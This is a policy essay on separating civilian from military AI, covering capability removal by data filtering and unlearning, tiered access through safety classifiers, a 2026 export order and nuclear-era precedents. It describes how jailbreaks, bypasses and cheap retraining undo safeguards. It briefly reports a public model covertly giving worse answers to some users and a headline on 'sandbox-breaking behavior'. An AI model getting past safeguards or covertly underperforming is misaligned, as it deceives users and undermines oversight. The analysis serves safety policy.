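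*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's more specific account of its open-weight model of the same name. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company expanded the later stages of training. Moonshot attributed this to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That somewhat understates the role of the security tasks, but much of the ability did come with broad training in code.

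Biology has a similar overlap. Many gene therapies use small viruses, called adeno-associated viruses, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Designers modify the virus's outer shell, but some changes stop it from assembling. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which AI models predicted how genetic changes would affect assembly, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's most capable models beat protein language models, specialized systems trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task.

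Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is far from designing a dangerous virus. It still shows a problem with removing such abilities, because the models had no training specific to this task that a developer could leave out. They made their predictions using general biological reasoning, which medical researchers also need.

### Leaving material out of the training data

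The most direct method is to delete text on a dangerous subject before training starts, but that text is hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter. A keyword search first checked every document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged about one in ten. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples, then classified the flagged documents by their meaning. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

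O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss in these models' performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

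They also tried to train the missing knowledge back in, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which had typically failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is still not much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of such a run at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training material would be the greater obstacle, because the training set they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using facts it is given later, and the filtered models did well when a question came with a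 passage containing the answer.

A filter that removes whole documents also removes useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless substitute for separating weapons knowledge from the science around it. When trained on token-filtered data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it was only as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on tests of biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models.

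Developers of specialized biology models already rely on filtering their training data. Two well-known models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, were trained without large groups of viruses or their proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filter by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Performance on other proteins barely changed. At the largest size, filtering made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The average rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement, fell by 0.124.

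But most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. Recovering the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing. So a regulator who learned only that a developer had "removed viruses" from the data would not know which abilities the model had lost, or for how long.

### Unlearning after training

In unlearning, the developer takes a finished model and trains it further on two sets of examples, one from the dangerous subject and one from everything else. This training adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. Unlearning takes much less computation than filtering the data and training a new model, because the developer does not have to repeat the original training.

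O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a leading method of this type, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous examples. In ordinary use, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and had a similarly small effect on general abilities. It also stopped models from using dangerous facts supplied with the question, which filtering could not.

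The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even when the new text had nothing to do with biology, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A hospital that trained a model protected by unlearning on its own records could therefore weaken the safeguard by accident. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested another unlearning method on an 800-million-parameter model, and a small amount of further training reversed most of the effect. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it from the weights.

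Unlearning is still useful as a second safeguard alongside filtering, since each covers some of the other's weaknesses. But a model that has only been through unlearning is a poor candidate for a civilian version that anyone may download, because a test could find no dangerous knowledge in it on the day of release, and that result might not hold a week later.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

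In ordinary training, every example can adjust weights throughout the network, so what a model learns about viruses gets mixed in with everything else. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling which weights each example can change. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a dangerous subject, directs learning from examples on that subject into that part, and deletes it after training. In an early test on a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers marked only twenty virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part hurt the model's performance much more on text about biological threats than on general text, even after some retraining.

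Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The part of the network reserved for biology took up about 3 percent of one type of component and under 2 percent of another. Deleting it removed more biology knowledge than filtering did in models with the same level of other knowledge, but the model needed about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

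Shilov and colleagues then counted how many steps of further training brought biology back to the level of an ordinary model:

| Removal method | Steps until biology returned |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to a reserved part and deleting it | 350 |

Confinement lasted as long as the strictest filter, and it retained more of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter had thrown away.

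Its other advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes, which are inevitable with so many documents. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the aim was to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model retained only as much Spanish from the unlabeled text as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Once the reserved part had started to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

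Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. After one training run, they could use the model with any combination of modules, and it performed about as well as five separately filtered models that together took five times as much training. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

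They also acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, which is quite different from breaking into a computer. They also did not test how later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the modules. At Moonshot, hacking ability grew during those stages.

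### What happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version without the removal, so comparing the two shows the effect at near-frontier scale.

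As Maier describes the test, the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of the two versions, the previous Kimi model and a rival open-weight model:

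| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the version without the removal had improved on Kimi K3 by 57 points, and the released model kept about 48 of them. Kimi K3 was already a fairly strong starting point. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The American testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.

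The effect may have been small because the material was removed too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so removing material at that point could not take away what K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might achieve more. Another plausible explanation is that attacks depend mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Both explanations are probably partly right, but a developer can fix only the timing. If programming skill is the main cause, a developer could lower the hacking score much further only by making the model worse at programming, which few customers would want.

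According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would push forward the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because stronger proprietary models had been public for at least three months. Under such a standard, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. This standard may slow the spread of the newest abilities, but it cannot define a civilian model, because an ability too dangerous to release in one quarter becomes acceptable in the next.

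### The denaturing precedent

Nuclear planners once had a similar hope. In March 1946, a group of advisers to a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson proposed that an international authority own and run all dangerous nuclear activities and leave the safe ones to individual countries. David Lilienthal led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. To enlarge the safe category, the Acheson–Lilienthal report relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still run a reactor, but nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Separating the isotopes again would take a large plant and considerable skill because they are chemically identical.

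Newspapers took this to mean that science had found a way to make nuclear fuel harmless, which was more than the report had claimed. In April, a group of Manhattan Project scientists explained through the State Department that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, he warned that the public had overestimated denaturing. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection, sanctions and the veto, so no international authority ever tried denaturing as a safeguard.

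Later weapons work showed that denaturing was not a general solution. For plutonium, the denaturing isotope was plutonium-240, which tends to set off the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Better bomb designs reduced that problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, a fact it made public in 1977. The Department of Energy later concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes could be used in a weapon. Denaturing has held up much better for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel is in effect denatured and turning it into bomb material still takes an enrichment plant.

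Denaturing therefore worked when reversing it required a big industrial facility, and failed when bomb designers learned to use impure plutonium. Removing dangerous abilities from an AI model is easier to reverse. In the small experiments, doing so took tens of dollars of computing and some suitable text. The removal may also fail as models improve, if they can work out what their developers left out, as Anthropic's models did with virus shells.

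If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the first weakness matters much less, because outsiders cannot freely retrain a model they do not have. But much of the protection then comes from server security, and the developer could still serve the full model from another machine.

### Which abilities can be removed

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents, which a developer can find and leave out. Filtering has done little to prevent tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, and they suggest this is because such tendencies do not depend on any particular fact. Programming skill is an ability rather than a tendency, but it poses much the same problem for a filter because a model learns it from millions of ordinary programs and exercises.

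Dangerous abilities therefore range from easy to hard to remove. The details of how a particular virus became more transmissible are fairly easy to remove, at least while few documents contain them. The ability to predict a mutation's effect is harder to remove, since a model can partly infer the effect from other proteins or general biology. The ability to find software flaws is among the hardest. Abilities may also become harder to remove as models improve, because better reasoning can make up for missing facts. However, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering removes more as models grow. Their largest models were far too small to show the kind of reasoning in Anthropic's result, so it is still unknown which effect is stronger in frontier models.

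Even when removing dangerous abilities from a model works, it may take away the abilities some civilian users need most. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, and a company defending old software needs one that can find vulnerabilities in it.

### What a military buyer would do with the reduced model

An armed force could use the reduced model immediately, because most military work does not involve making weapons. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a model that answers customers' questions can analyze intelligence, one that helps doctors diagnose patients can help sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan them for an army. None of these uses requires virology or nuclear physics, so removing both completely would not prevent them.

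For work that did need the missing knowledge, the buyer could supply it. Filtered models can use facts included in the prompt, and defense laboratories could draw those facts from their own libraries, including classified ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be an advantage, since a company could give trusted customers access to a restricted database and keep everyone else out. A buyer with enough money could also pay the developer for a version with nothing removed. With modules like those of Roland and colleagues, the developer would only need to leave one switched on.

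The abilities that developers can remove most cleanly are ones that the American armed forces have little lawful use for as weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, though its defensive programs still need the science. It does not need a commercial model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because its own laboratories design them. But the armed forces do conduct cyber operations, so they have a use for hacking, the ability that Moonshot found hardest to remove.

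Removing knowledge of biological weapons from a widely available model is still worthwhile, because it makes the model less useful to a terrorist or a careless amateur and had little downside in the experiments. But the resulting division between more and less dangerous models doesn't match the division between military and civilian ones. A vaccine laboratory may need the full model, while an army's supply office can use the reduced one.

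## Giving one model two levels of access

A developer can leave dangerous abilities in a model and control who can use them. Anthropic has done this since June 2026, selling one model under two names. The public gets Claude Fable, which has filters on dangerous subjects, and vetted users get Claude Mythos, which has some of those filters switched off. Three days after the launch, a government order led Anthropic to take both versions offline.

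### How Fable differs from Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable adds safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and stop the main model from handling them. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a request sets one off, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

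Someone whose harmless question is wrongly flagged therefore still gets a decent answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the model refused. At launch, Anthropic set the classifiers to go off easily. They rerouted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and in the remaining sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

Anthropic first released Mythos 5, with its cyber filters off, to members of Project Glasswing, the program through which it had been supplying Mythos Preview to cyber defenders and operators of critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview went to about 150 organizations. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Mythos 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on. The company can thus set each filter separately,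 and could in principle offer many more than two levels of access.

The classifiers did well in Anthropic's tests. When they blocked requests instead of rerouting them, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to get around the classifiers. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress toward one in a short trial. Another outside tester sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable complied with none.

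A thousand hours is short compared with the time the public will spend trying to find jailbreaks. Anthropic thought ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could spot an attacker before the damage spread. This required records, so the company began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

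### The safety margin

When it relaunched Fable in July, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (authorized break-ins to find weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
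| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The high-risk category includes the everyday work of security professionals. According to Anthropic, the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones only in who is doing the work and who authorized it. A classifier has little reliable evidence about either, since anyone can claim to have permission.

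Classifiers also make mistakes, so Anthropic has them block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. A larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from minor bypasses, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only harmless requests that the margin had blocked.

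The boundary depends partly on what competitors' models can do. Fable is supposed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and to be more permissive about flaws they could easily find. A rival's release can therefore make a forbidden task permitted, as it can under Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In biology, the safety margin initially covered nearly the whole subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design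 were still rerouted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Anthropic's examples show why those fields are harder to open up. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from scientists isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could look much like one from an attacker, and a capable attacker would try to make the two look even more alike.

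The filters also affect work that has nothing to do with attacks. When Anthropic released version 5.1 on September 1, its own results showed Fable scoring below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), attributes the gap to cyber safeguards going off on tasks with no cyber content. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the original Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

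Testers could see those reroutings, but at launch Fable also gave deliberately worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier models, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic began openly rerouting these requests too, according to Understanding AI. Outsiders cannot determine what the public version can do unless they know which model answered.

### How often a rerouting catches misuse

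A rerouted request is weak evidence that the person behind it is malicious. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious. The classifiers reroute 50,000 sessions, the top of the range Anthropic reported, including 99 of the malicious ones. Only about 0.2% of the rerouted sessions would then be malicious.

| | Rerouted | Not rerouted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
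| Malicious sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 49,901 | 949,999 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 50,000 rerouted sessions are malicious, or about 0.2 percent. The classifiers miss almost nothing, yet nearly everyone they stop is innocent, because harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. In general:

share of reroutings that catch misuse = (share of misuse caught × share of sessions that are malicious) ÷ share of sessions rerouted

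With these figures, that is 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.00198.

The misuse rate is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even under large changes to it. With ten times as many malicious sessions and the same number of reroutings, the share of reroutings that catch misuse rises to about 2 percent. Better classifiers that caught the same 99 sessions with 55 percent fewer reroutings would bring the share to only 0.44 percent. For half of all reroutings to catch misuse, the classifiers could reroute no more than 99 of the nearly one million harmless sessions.

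The filter can still be worth using. For each malicious session it stops, about 500 people get an answer from a slightly worse model, and most people would accept that if the session would have led to an attack on a hospital's network. The low share of malicious sessions among those rerouted matters more if a government wants to use the filter as a boundary between kinds of work. An inspector who found weapons-grade uranium at a power plant would have good evidence of weapons work, but one who examined a list of 50,000 rerouted sessions would mostly find programmers, nurses and biology students.

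The burden also falls unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. A tax accountant may never set off a classifier, but a virologist may do so all day, and so often pays Fable's higher price to use an older model.

### Vetting the user

Trusted access is an arrangement that gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. It adds the information that a classifier lacks, such as who the user is, what the user's job is, and whether anyone has authorized the work. By October 2026, Anthropic's program for security professionals had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

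| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

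Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance. It must also supply evidence of its expertise, such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer. Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

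The owner's consent is a better marker than anything in the text of a request because it separates a test from an attack even when both use identical commands. It also rules out most offensive military hacking, since an enemy does not give permission. But it doesn't separate military users from civilian ones. The program accepts government red teams, and an air force testing its own network would have the owner's consent just as a bank would. Anthropic also relies heavily on paperwork to verify consent, since it cannot watch the owner give it.

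OpenAI has a similar program, called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), the company limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes further safeguards in its next generation of models. Classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the account across many conversations. The second check should remove some false alarms, and a pattern over several weeks is better evidence about a person than one odd question. The drawback is that the company has to monitor its customers more closely.

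Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement through two updates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November 9, confirms that Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model. Security and biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

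Large business customers can now also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. There, Anthropic limits the task instead of checking the person. This may be the more promising approach for narrow jobs, because a customer who can only run a code scanner has fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can enter any prompt.

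The arrangement also depends on the fallback model being too weak to help an attacker much. As paddo points out, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. With Fable 5.2, biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, but cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

None of these controls would stop a thief who had copied the weights.

### The export order of June 2026

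On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would now need a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" in the world (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

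The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. The episode showed how much control a government or anyone else has over a hosted model if they can give orders to its host. If the models' weights had been public, no government could have recalled every copy, let alone within hours.

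The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards in the same way. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Fable's safeguards kept similar abilities from the public. If officials doubted those safeguards, they had reason to treat both versions alike. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

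Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had given no details, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results, and that recalling a product over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

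Anthropic later tested several weaker models and reported that they could match what Fable had done in Amazon's report. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger case about this particular bypass. Its case was weaker on the more general worry, because it had itself predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation, since the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Rasser finds that plausible but thinks the process was faulty even if the government's technical case was sound. Nobody had a trusted procedure for testing Amazon's finding or choosing a proportionate remedy.

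Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger. The order barred a German hospital and a British bank from using Fable, but as written it would have let malicious Americans keep using it.

### How the models came back

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials' main difficulty was knowing who the users were, because Mythos had a short list of named organizations, while Fable was open to anyone with an account.

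By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment of the old safeguards makes the worldwide shutdown harder to justify, though the officials who ordered it had about a day to decide, while CAISI's testers had two weeks.

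Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was.

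### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". Under those rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An engineer may therefore need a license to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same building.

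A hosted AI model does not fit this pattern well. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, no software crosses the border when a foreigner uses a model hosted in the United States. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit against the order, arguing that it went beyond any power Congress had given the government. A month later, after the order was gone, Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled.

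The government's best argument is that an attacker wants the model's help and has little use for the file of weights, so a law that covers only the file would miss most of the danger. An answer might also contain controlled technical information, and sending that abroad could count as an export in the ordinary sense. But these points support controls on particular answers, which is roughly what Fable's classifiers already attempt. They give much less support to a ban on all requests from foreigners, including harmless ones such as help with a spreadsheet.

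If hosted access counts as an export, AI companies may have to check their users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Anthropic can ask a few thousand security professionals for their passports. Collecting passports from the users of a mass-market product would take far longer than an order with immediate effect allows, and the company would then hold identity documents for much of the public.

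### Government approval of GPT-5.6's first customers

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government took a different approach with OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

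The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Fortune (2026) also reports that customers first needed government clearance. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. Altman's memo, which supports the reports of government approval, is the strongest evidence because he wrote it for staff who had to carry out the arrangement.

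OpenAI accepted the limits but objected to them as a long-term default, because they kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders. CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, which rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models before release.

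Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may have been legally free to ignore the request, but it had just seen the government use an emergency order to force a competitor's best models off the market. For about two weeks, officials in effect decided which companies could use a commercial product, with no published criteria and no clear way to appeal.

The approvals depended on how much the government trusted each customer, not on whether the customer's work was civilian or military. Private companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on the same day.

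## Moving weapons work to a government developer

Access controls separate customers that a company or government trusts from those it doesn't. A government could instead divide the developers, with its own staff or contractors building military AI on government sites and private companies building AI for everyone else. The nuclear weapons program worked roughly this way. But the American government owns a small share of AI computing power and has mostly run copies of commercial models on its own secure sites.

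### Who owned the nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States and of nearly every plant that could make it. Congress took little from anyone by creating this monopoly, because no private nuclear industry existed and the Army had paid for the plants during the war.

Congress relaxed the monopoly in stages. From 1954, companies could own reactors but had to lease the fuel from the government. Congress let companies own the fuel in 1964, and from 1969 utilities could pay a government plant to enrich their own uranium.

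The weapons plants remained government property, though contractors ran them. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of AT&T ran Sandia. DuPont built and operated the Savannah River plant in South Carolina for a fee of one dollar. The government assigned the work, paid the costs and owned the product, while the contractor supplied managers and engineers. Under the same system today, a company called Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

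Contractors could learn things at government sites that helped them in civilian markets. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State from 1946 until the mid-1960s, and during that time it became a leading seller of reactors to utilities.

### Plants that served both sides

Some of the plants also did both kinds of work. The government built its three large enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, to supply the weapons program. It stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, and the plants turned increasingly to reactor fuel for utilities. But the Ohio plant also made highly enriched uranium for the Navy's reactors until the early 1990s. At Hanford, the N Reactor made plutonium for bombs, and from 1966 its steam also drove a public utility's generators.

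One case continues today at the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, which has made tritium for the weapons program since 2003. Modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The previous reactor that made it for the program stopped regular production in 1988. At Watts Bar, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority puts rods containing lithium into the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. A government plant in South Carolina then extracts the gas. The reactor also supplies electricity to the public under an ordinary NRC license.

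A 1982 law forbids the government to use plutonium from licensed civilian reactors in weapons. The law does not cover tritium, because tritium is not a fissile material. In this case, the legal boundary depends on the material because it could not be based on the site or the owner.

The two programs separated more cleanly at later stages. Only the weapons program needed a factory that shaped plutonium into bomb cores, like Rocky Flats in Colorado, or one that assembled warheads, like Pantex in Texas. At those stages, a plant's owner and fence therefore reliably distinguished weapons work from civilian work.

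### Who has the computers, the money and the staff

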